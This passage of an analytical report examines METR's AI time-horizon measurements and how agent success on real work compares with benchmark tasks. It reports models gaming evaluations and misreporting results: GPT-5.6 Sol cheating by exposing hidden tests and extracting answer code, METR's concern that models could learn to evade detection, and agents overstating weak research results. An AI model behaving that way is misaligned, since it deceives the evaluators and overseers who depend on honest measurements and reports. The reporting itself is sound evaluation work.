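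Running the same tasks more often would do little to improve the estimates, because an agent's runs at a task usually all succeed or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened for 83% of model-task pairs, whereas METR's curve with a shared slope would predict about 60% if the runs were independent.

A few tasks can greatly change the estimates near the top of the range. About 15% of METR's suite is public, so a developer could have trained a model on those tasks. When METR removed them, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

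Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, whose five machine learning research tasks are public. On one of them, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On three others, the success rate rose from 25% or 50% to between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also strong at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR therefore thinks that the scores are legitimate and that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a result.

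The change from the original suite to Time Horizon 1.1, which moved individual models' horizons by up to 57%, provides a direct test of this sensitivity. METR changed its test software at the same time, but for some models it published enough results to separate the two changes:

| Model | Original tasks, old software | Original tasks, new software | Enlarged suite, new software |
|---|---|---|---|
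| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 119 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | 320 min |

For o3, the new software lowered the horizon by 17% and the new tasks then raised it by 53%. The net increase was 27%, so comparing only the first and last figures would miss that the two changes partly offset each other. For GPT-4o, the new software changed the horizon more than the new tasks did. These figures include chance variation between runs, so they don't measure either effect exactly.

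METR's way of choosing tasks may introduce a further bias. Like most benchmark developers, it mainly creates tasks that current models can't do but that models may manage within one or two years. If its staff are good at guessing which tasks those are, the suite will contain too many tasks on which AI is about to improve. METR acknowledges this possible bias but doesn't estimate its size.

### The software and the token budget

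The new test software, Inspect, did not change scores consistently across tasks. On the original suite, 51 tasks had higher average scores in the old software, Vivaria, and 31 in Inspect. Only three tasks showed a statistically significant difference. METR examined the tasks with the largest differences and found no common cause.

The agents that METR (2026) tested in Claude Code and Codex made some avoidable mistakes. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, which limited how many times it could query a function, it used most of its queries in an automated script that never printed the results. Better instructions might prevent some of these failures, in which case the measured horizon underestimates what the model can do.

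The scoring can also be wrong. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR then rescored those runs.

To check whether agents had enough tokens, METR recalculated the horizon at successive token limits, counting every run that hadn't finished by a given limit as a failure. If the horizon is still rising at the highest limit, a larger budget might raise it further. The horizon for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, but it barely changed when METR repeated the test with four times as many. METR's result covers one model, and most of the tasks take people less than a day. Agents might run out of tokens more often on much longer tasks.

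### When a model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1 before the model's general release and could not reach a reliable time-horizon estimate. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its standard simple scaffold.

METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions on one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

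METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. METR endorses none of the three as a robust measurement.

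When a model cheats on a run, counting that run as a failure underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving such runs out means the remaining ones aren't a random sample. If the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise solve, this removes likely failures and makes the estimated time horizon too long.

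Discarding attempts also removes the most useful data. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that some of these attempts were on METR's most informative tasks. Several long tasks had no runs left, and little data remained to show where the model starts to fail. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, but the longest task in the suite takes about 30 hours. Both higher estimates depend on the shape of the curve for tasks far longer than any METR tested.

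METR also considered benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend. Together, these suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. That makes 270 hours implausible, but it doesn't make 11.3 hours a reliable measurement. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

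Cheating also makes models harder to compare. Transformer notes that by METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. That ranking could reflect how often each model cheated as well as how capable it was. METR thinks the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get a different horizon for the same model.

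METR can rescore only the cheating it detects. An undetected exploit counts as a success and lengthens the estimated horizon. METR also warns that future models might show less misbehaviour because they have learned to evade detection. A drop in the rate of detected cheating would then make the estimate look more trustworthy when it was less so.

### The long trend and the latest figure

The same uncertainty can make one model's horizon almost useless but hardly affect the long-run trend. If we measure growth from GPT-2's two-second horizon in 2019, the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 gives an average doubling time of 6.4 months and the upper end gives 5.0 months. Over the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the lower end gives a doubling time of more than ten months and the upper end gives less than a month and a half, if we treat GPT-5's horizon as exact.

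The disputed horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol affects the long-run average doubling time only moderately. Measured from GPT-2, the average is 6.2 months if Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours and 4.7 months if it is 270 hours. Errors in the oldest horizons also matter little. METR says it makes no real difference to the trend whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

The evidence for rapid growth on the kind of task METR uses is strong, and a long-run doubling time of roughly four to seven months is consistent with most of these corrections. Whether growth sped up in a particular year is less certain, because the evidence for that depends on a few models and on long tasks with estimated human times. The exact horizon of a single recent model is the least certain, so estimates of 11 hours for one model and 12 hours for another don't show which is more capable.

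## Success on real work compared with benchmark tasks

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would describe only tasks like METR's, which are self-contained, clearly worded and scored by a program. An employer wants to know how often an agent will succeed at the jobs people would give it at work. Measurements so far put that success rate well below what the headline horizons suggest, though the size of the gap depends greatly on who estimates the human time and what counts as success.

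### Messy tasks and stricter reviewers

METR itself published some of the earliest evidence of a gap. Kwa and colleagues listed five ways in which their tasks differ from most real work. A program scores every task, so none can require much judgment about what a good result is. No task includes other agents to cooperate or compete with. Few tasks limit the agent's resources, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment seldom changes unless the agent changes it.

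METR divided the differences between real work and benchmark tasks into 16 "messiness" factors, and used them to score every task that takes a person a minute or longer. Models did worse on the messier tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the newsletter Transformer, points out that no model in METR's study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

The 30% figure is out of date because the models behind it date from 2025 or earlier. Splitting the tasks in half by messiness also mixes messiness with length, if messier tasks take people longer. Whether messiness slows progress matters more for a forecast, and Kwa and colleagues saw no sign that it did. Models improved about as fast on the messier half as on the rest.

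But a program scores the messier half too, and people who receive work often want more than a program can check. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), software maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, rejected half of the changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, because of poor code quality and broken conventions.

A rejection rate that high could leave an agent with no 50% time horizon at all. Suppose reviewers rejected half of an agent's passing solutions, whatever the length of the task. An agent that passes the tests 90% of the time would then produce acceptable work 45% of the time, and even one that always passed would only just reach 50%. In practice, reviewers probably reject fewer short, simple changes, so the agent would have a horizon, but a much shorter one.

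The comparison is a little unfair to agents, because maintainers also send back changes written by people, who then revise them. An agent could also revise its work if it received the comments, but someone would still have to write those comments, which is part of the work the employer hoped to hand over.

### The case against the METR graph

Witkin argues that the messier half should have been METR's main result, and that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the benchmark as it stands. Much of the argument concerns the human times. METR had already published some of the evidence; for example, it found that its own maintainers worked 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors. Witkin adds objections about leaked solutions, recruitment and pay.

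About 34% of the tasks in HCAST, which supplies most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 task families in METR's original suite. Eleven consisted of tasks with public solutions, and another ten of tasks that were themselves public. A model that had seen a solution in training could pass a task without the skill it is meant to test. When METR removed the public tasks, most models' horizons barely changed, though Opus 4.6's fell sharply. That check doesn't cover private tasks whose solutions are online.

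METR found its contractors mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and Witkin says each task had about three successful timings. So few people, recruited this way, are a poor sample of programmers, let alone of humans in general. This matters less for comparing models with one another, since they are all measured against the same human times.

The contractors also earned an hourly wage, which could reward working slowly if they had nothing else to do. Suppose three people on $75 an hour each need about two hours for a task, and the fastest gets a bonus equal to the hourly rate multiplied by the average time, here $150. Taking an extra hour earns one of them another $75 and gives up a one-in-three chance of the bonus, which is worth $50. But a contractor who finishes early and starts another task earns the same hourly rate and gets a new chance of a bonus. METR worried about the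 opposite incentive, to give up early and move on, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

METR had not commented when the essay appeared, but its paper addresses this kind of objection, arguing that even if the horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead within a decade to agents that do days or weeks of human work. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so with a doubling time of seven months it would delay any milestone by roughly two years.

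Witkin answers that the errors aren't uniform. A true expert might do METR's longest tasks far faster than the contractors did but could save almost no time on a two-second task, so growth would be slower than it looks. If METR's human times are 5 to 18 times too long for tasks near Opus 4.6's horizon but correct for tasks near GPT-2's, we estimate that there were 10 to 12 doublings between the two models instead of 14.4. The average doubling time would then be seven to eight months instead of 5.8.

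That is a real correction, but the growth would still be very fast. Witkin has a much stronger case against equating Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon with 12 hours of an experienced professional's work.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe delegated work directly, because their own researchers use agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026; second edition, November) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the highest spending at $23,000 a day.

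The tasks are whatever researchers asked the agents to do. For the September edition, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and grouped the requests by how long a person would probably have needed. It left out requests whose outcome was uncertain. This may favour tasks with a clear result, a bias that critics also see in benchmarks.

The November edition also groups tasks by estimated human effort. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share that agents completed without human intervention:

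| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

"Without human intervention" is a demanding condition. In the September edition, which covered the months up to July, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. If an agent finishes 60% of its tasks, half of them after a correction, its unassisted success rate is 30%. A researcher may also step in to fix a problem that the agent would have noticed a few steps later. METR's agents run to the end unsupervised, so they have the chance to recover.

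Success also varied widely with the kind of work. EconoTimes reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Task length alone wouldn't predict this difference. A person monitoring a training run for three hours may make only a few decisions, while writing code for three hours requires many, most of which affect later code.

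At a 46% success rate, handing an agent a three-hour task still saves time on average if checking the result takes less than about 83 minutes. This helps to explain how researchers can rely on agents that fail more often than they succeed. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes human direction, so the claim is compatible with the low success rates of agents working unassisted.

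Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on the model released in October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI is automating some components of the work, but people remain involved.

### A gap of 33 to 41 times

Naam compares the two companies' internal results with METR-style horizons that he estimates from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the estimates for matching models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a scenario for rapid AI progress, are more than 110 times as long as either company's internal horizon.

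Naam also gives an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 177 times Google's. By these ratios, the internal horizons are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

We can roughly check the first of these using the two bands in the table. In October, success fell from 46% to 35% when task length doubled. Drawing METR's type of curve through the midpoints of the two bands gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% figure is an extrapolation to tasks far shorter than those in either band, but it is close to Naam's. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon does seem to be minutes rather than hours.

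The benchmark side of the comparison is less reliable, because Naam has to convert one index into another to get a horizon. METR's November results put the 50% horizon of recent models at about a working week. METR's 50% horizon is usually five times its 80% horizon, so the 80% horizon would be about eight hours, less than a third of Naam's 26.7 hours. Eight hours is still 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The gap of 133 times therefore looks exaggerated, but the gap of 33 to 41 times roughly matches METR's own figures.

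### How much of the gap is real?

Part of the gap may come from differences in how OpenAI and METR measure task length. METR's contractors are new to the code, so if OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the project, the same job would count as much longer on METR's scale. Correcting for the difference in speed between METR's contractors and the code's maintainers would shrink the gap from 33–41 times to between two and eight times. At 50% success, where the gap is about 18 times, the largest correction would close it completely.

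This is the largest correction, but it is uncertain because METR compared the two groups on only a few repairs, and an AI's estimate of how long "a human" would take could refer to either kind of person. Still, the two horizons rely on such different measures of time that the ratio of 33 between them can't mean that benchmarks exaggerate ability by a factor of 33.

Some requests may also be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to speed up a program that is already as fast as it can be. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, but real requests aren't screened this way. Impossible requests especially affect time horizons at high success rates. If 10% of the requests behind OpenAI's October figures were impossible, the curve through the two bands would give an 80% horizon of 26 minutes on the rest, instead of 16. If 20% were impossible, that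 horizon would be 44 minutes, and no improvement in the agents could raise the success rate across all requests above 80%.

Naam addresses this objection in an addendum, along with two others: that the Epoch index may not be the right measure, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. He says Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and criticises it for making METR redact the most compelling evidence from a report on its internal use of AI. His comparison therefore covers OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, whose agents could be doing better or worse.

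The effect of researchers choosing which tasks to delegate is harder to judge. They will learn not to delegate jobs that always fail, which raises the measured success rate. As the agents improve, researchers will also delegate harder jobs, which lowers it. A fixed set of tasks avoids this problem. The October tasks in the two-to-four-hour band may differ from the March ones, so the rise from 23% to 46% could be larger or smaller than the improvement on any given task.

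Multiplying these corrections together wouldn't show that the gap is closed, because they come from different tasks and some may overlap. But they can affect how we interpret the gap even if they don't close it. Naam attributes it largely to the messiness of real work and to a selection bias in benchmarks, which favour tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong. That explanation is plausible, and METR's messiness results support it, but we can't tell from the ratio of 33 to 41 how much of the gap messiness causes.

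At OpenAI in October, agents finished four-to-eight-hour jobs on their own about one time in three. An eight-hour 80% horizon on METR's tasks therefore doesn't mean that an employer can expect agents to finish a day's work four times out of five.

### Is the gap growing?

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. Such a claim depends heavily on the curve, as the figures for March and October show.

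| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, separate slope for each month | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80%, separate slope for each month | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| Either, one slope for both months | – | 4 times March's | 3.5 months |

Success rose in both task-length bands, and proportionally more in the longer one. The October curve is therefore flatter, so the 80% horizon barely moves despite these gains. If the curves are given the same slope, the same four percentages imply that both horizons doubled every three and a half months, almost exactly METR's latest estimate for its own tasks.

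METR found the same sensitivity when it measured Opus 4.6. We can't tell from two bands which slope is right, because both lie far above the task length at which success reaches 80%. Agents may have gained little reliability on short tasks, which would support Naam and matter a great deal to anyone who wants to stop checking the agents' work. But results on the longer tasks don't suggest that progress inside OpenAI is slower than on benchmarks.

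### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that clients have already paid for, so it doesn't need estimates of human time. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how agents receive freelance projects in fields such as architecture, 3D modelling, video, audio and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with a professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the test contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total.

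The last two rows of the table come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The Center for AI Safety used stronger scaffolds for the three models in the middle rows than for those it tested at launch, so the early part of the rise isn't due to the models alone. The Decoder reports a slightly higher rate for Fable 5, 16.1%.

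GPT-6 Astra's result on freelance projects is a rough test of whether a time horizon predicts success on paid work. The average project is worth $600, which is 12 hours of work at $50 an hour, the lowest rate METR pays its contractors. If GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of 40 hours and its success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did, it should complete about 73% of 12-hour tasks, but it completed about 21% of the freelance projects.

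Much of that shortfall probably comes from the subject matter. METR's tasks are mainly software and research, and an agent that can train a small model may still be unable to produce a usable architectural drawing. Clients also judge work by how it looks and sounds, and a video that looks wrong is useless to them even if it meets every written requirement. The result shows that METR's horizon doesn't apply to freelance work in general, but it is weaker evidence about how agents do on messy programming jobs.

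In 13 months, the share of projects on which the best agents matched professionals rose from one in 40 to two in five. This rise makes it harder to argue that success on real work is falling further behind success on benchmark tasks.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has also tested agents on its own staff's work. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, one researcher gave agents three tasks that people there had done, and the agents failed all of them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) extended the idea to a larger set of regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard they apply to employees.

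The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They failed every task, because a task counts as ready to automate only if a model meets all of its requirements. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back each piece of work if a person had submitted it.

The formula for long chains helps explain how agents can meet a fair share of the requirements on average yet complete no tasks. If a task has ten requirements and an agent has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it would meet all ten 60% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the agents mostly met the easier ones. Even so, the average can rise a long way before agents complete many tasks, and then the number completed may rise quickly.

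The failures were often errors of judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer had made a simple one. The agents did better at coding and data analysis, where the instructions were clearer.

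Newer models still fall short of the standard for employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's own index, and none met it.

Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch AI removed that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. Removing tasks that agents have mastered keeps the average score down, so the 65% excludes some work that agents can already do.

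## Whether long task horizons show general capability

GPT-6 Astra has an even chance of finishing software and research tasks that would take a person a working week, but it failed every piece of regular work Epoch AI gave it. How surprising this is depends on what a long time horizon shows about an agent.

A long task horizon might show general competence. An agent that finishes a long task usually has to plan, keep track of what it has done and recover from mistakes, and those abilities should help with long tasks in any subject. A weaker claim is that a horizon tracks one broad factor that makes some models better than others at most things, and that it measures this factor best in software.

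Few people state the strong claim outright, but some forecasts depend on something close to it. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, argues that tenfold growth a year suggests a median of three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work, even though it predicts that growth will slow. According to Witkin, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has called METR's test the best benchmark available. METR doesn't make the strong claim. It describes AI capabilities as uneven and expects horizons on economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

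On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, an agent with a 40-hour horizon succeeds on 99% of ten-minute tasks. If the strong claim were right and the horizon measured general competence, that agent should manage almost any ten-minute job at a computer.

Models in 2025 failed a similar test. Their horizons on METR's tasks were already an hour or more, but *Where's my ten minute AGI?* points out that they completed little more than 40% of the tasks in OSWorld, a set of simple desktop jobs that took people a median of 112 seconds. The same models could quickly find facts in texts that would take a person days to read, though METR wouldn't count such easily divided work as one long task.

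### Time horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared horizons in software with those in other fields. It used published scores from nine existing benchmarks and estimated how long their tasks take people. It then fitted METR's usual curve, with an allowance for guessing on multiple-choice questions:

c + (1 − c) / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly, t is the human time and h is the horizon. With four options, c is 25%, so the predicted success rate never falls below 25%.

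Only an overall score is available for many benchmarks, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope β. In those cases, METR used the average slope from its own suite, where each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8, and looked for the horizon that would produce the published score.

OSWorld shows roughly how this works. People succeed on only 72% of its tasks, so METR lengthens the human times to account for the failures, and 112 seconds becomes 155. Suppose every task took 155 seconds and an agent completed 40% of them. Its odds of success would be two to three, which makes the tasks about two-thirds of a doubling longer than its horizon, so the horizon would be about 97 seconds. METR's actual calculation uses the full range of task lengths.

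The results cover models up to about spring 2025, so the levels are out of date.

| Field | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, mathematics and programming contests | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating desktops and websites | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

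Time horizons grew exponentially or slightly faster in every field where METR could measure their growth. Agents that operate computers were about two years behind. At a doubling time of four months, two years is six doublings, or a factor of 64, which fits the gap in the table.

The similar growth supports the weak claim, and the different levels count against the strong one. But a short horizon in some field doesn't necessarily mean that agents plan badly there. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which make an agent fail however good its plan is.

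The different growth rates are also compatible with a single underlying ability. For example, if a model's ability rises by two points a year and each doubling of task length makes software tasks 0.6 points harder, the software horizon doubles every 3.6 months. In a field where each doubling makes tasks 3.3 points harder, the same improvement doubles the horizon every 20 months. Models that lead in one field and trail in another would be better evidence against a single ability.

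### When longer tasks aren't harder

A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for AI. METR's main analysis left out benchmarks where doubling the task length divided most models' odds of success by less than 1.28.

Video questions did not meet this requirement. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. That would give it a time horizon of about 17 hours, which seems implausibly long for a model from 2024.

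Most of a long video may be irrelevant to the question, so METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions with notes on which parts of the video matter. Doubling the length of the relevant parts lowered success by less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance. METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question doesn't grow with the length of the video. If so, these tasks lack the chain of dependent steps that makes long software tasks hard.

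Price was no better a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 didn't vary significantly with what the client paid. METR had expected these jobs to resemble its own software tasks.

On a set of hard science questions, the time humans took predicted the results of a weak model, GPT-4 Turbo, but barely predicted those of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The relationship between task length and difficulty can therefore weaken as models approach a perfect score, and the time horizon then stops being a useful summary.

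METR's comparison also covers only a small part of human work. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that none of these benchmarks test. Researchers may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect AI to improve soon, which would make rapid growth look more widespread than it is.

### One score for many tests

Broad indexes also support the weak claim. Epoch AI's index rises with the time horizon. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) compared METR's horizons with a similar combined score, which accounted for 98% of the variation in horizons across 14 reasoning models (R² = 0.977).

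This close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Any two skills that improved over the same period would be strongly correlated, even if neither affected the other. Among children aged 4 to 14, for example, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Comparing models released at about the same time would be a better test, but 14 models are too few for that.

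The indexes also consist largely of tests that a program can mark, so a strong correlation between them and METR's software tasks is little evidence of how well agents do work that a program can't mark.

### Judging arguments and designing tests

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tasks of that second kind. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

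The second task was probably LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), which METR (2026) had used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes LMCA, in which each item pairs a position with a critique of it. Experts can often agree on whether an objection to utilitarianism is any good, even though nobody can mark a model's answer to whether utilitarianism is true. They rate each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as clarity, correctness and how much it damages the position, and then give it an overall rating.

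One argument is meant to derive an "ought" from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, since the premise only reports what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4 rated its strength at 0.9. Another critique is that the problem lies in the second premise, because calling all of her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. The experts rated that one between 0.95 and 1.

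A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts'. According to Epoch AI, the dataset now has 1,461 arguments and 2,140 expert ratings.

An expert takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique. If the strong claim is true, models with horizons of days should find this easy, so their poor performance is strong evidence against it.

The comparison with people has weaknesses. In the version Cooper and colleagues describe, one person rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and a model that disagrees with that person may sometimes be right. The researchers also deliberately added critiques on which the best AI judges disagreed, which makes the test especially hard for models. But a model could also score well for the wrong reason, by noticing that the long critiques written by the researchers are almost always strong.

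Cooper and colleagues' tests of 2025 models partly support the weak claim, because models that were better in general were also better at rating arguments. But letting the models reason first usually didn't help, although it greatly lengthened the lists that models could add up in Sinha and colleagues' tests. A model can check a sum as it goes along, but it can't check whether it has misread a philosophical premise.

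METR (2026) found a similar contrast in less abstract work. It tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that can recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a job that would take people weeks. METR also found that agents were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

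### Research with no answer to look up

Two experiments tested agents on the kind of research that AI companies want to automate. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 70, the models' methods would have raised it to 53 and 50.4. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

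Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task either. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence about whether they could have invented it. The results do show that knowing about a method isn't always enough to get its full benefit.

The human method is a demanding comparison because it was chosen for having worked, and nobody counts the human ideas that failed. A single researcher with the same budget might also have achieved only a small part of the gain. The overstated write-ups are harder to excuse, because a researcher who can't tell a weak result from a strong one will choose the wrong experiment to run next.

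Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions whose answers had not been published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had already answered the questions rejected both results. Two questions is a small sample, and these researchers may have been strict judges of answers other than their own. Still, in these two cases the agents' engineering was good enough to carry out a long research project, but they didn't produce research that the experts would accept.

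METR thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, an even stronger model, could fully automate AI research and development, despite its progress on verifiable tasks.

### Training on tasks that a program can check

Reinforcement learning may explain these results. Developers can reward a model for millions of successful attempts at programming and mathematics, because a program can check them. They can't do this as easily for choosing a research direction, because success is hard to define and may take months to appear.

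WeirdML V2, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, fits this explanation. Epoch AI notes that the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code, and that recent training has not focused on such conditions. A program can check the code in WeirdML V2 too, so a task's similarity to the training may matter more than whether it is verifiable.

*How to game the METR plot* gives an example from METR's suite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, yet METR put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the estimate. Only six samples were that long, mostly from hacking contests, and the post suggests that AI companies may have been careful with this skill because people can misuse it. If so, the model's horizon partly reflected its developer's policy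 on hacking.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They call AI transformative and expect rapid improvement to continue, but they think the speed of its effects on society will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. If the chasm is growing, forecasts of research automation based on METR's trend will give dates that are too early, and the error will grow each year.

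But agents are getting better at open-ended work too. Newsroom America reports that METR now rates models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That's hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Agents have also improved on paid freelance projects and in unassisted work inside OpenAI. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

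Whether the gap is growing can also depend on how one measures it. Suppose success rises from 80% to 95% on verifiable tasks and from 20% to 50% on open-ended ones. The gap in success rates has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 45, but agents used to fail four times as often on open-ended tasks as on verifiable ones, and now they fail ten times as often. Both descriptions are correct, and we can't tell from the results which one measures the gap in capability.

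### Why an exponential in hours may not be one in capability

In August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued that every measure of AI capability has this problem. To say that progress is speeding up, or that one improvement is twice as large as another, we need a scale with equal units. On a temperature scale, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. Exam scores don't have equal units. A pupil who gets six questions right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but we wouldn't say 50% better.

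Lewis doubts that each additional hour of time horizon represents an equal gain in capability. METR's corrected estimates give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that 426-minute increase would be a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes.

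METR's own curve allows another reading. The odds of success on it are (h/t)^β, so their logarithm is

β × (ln h − ln t)

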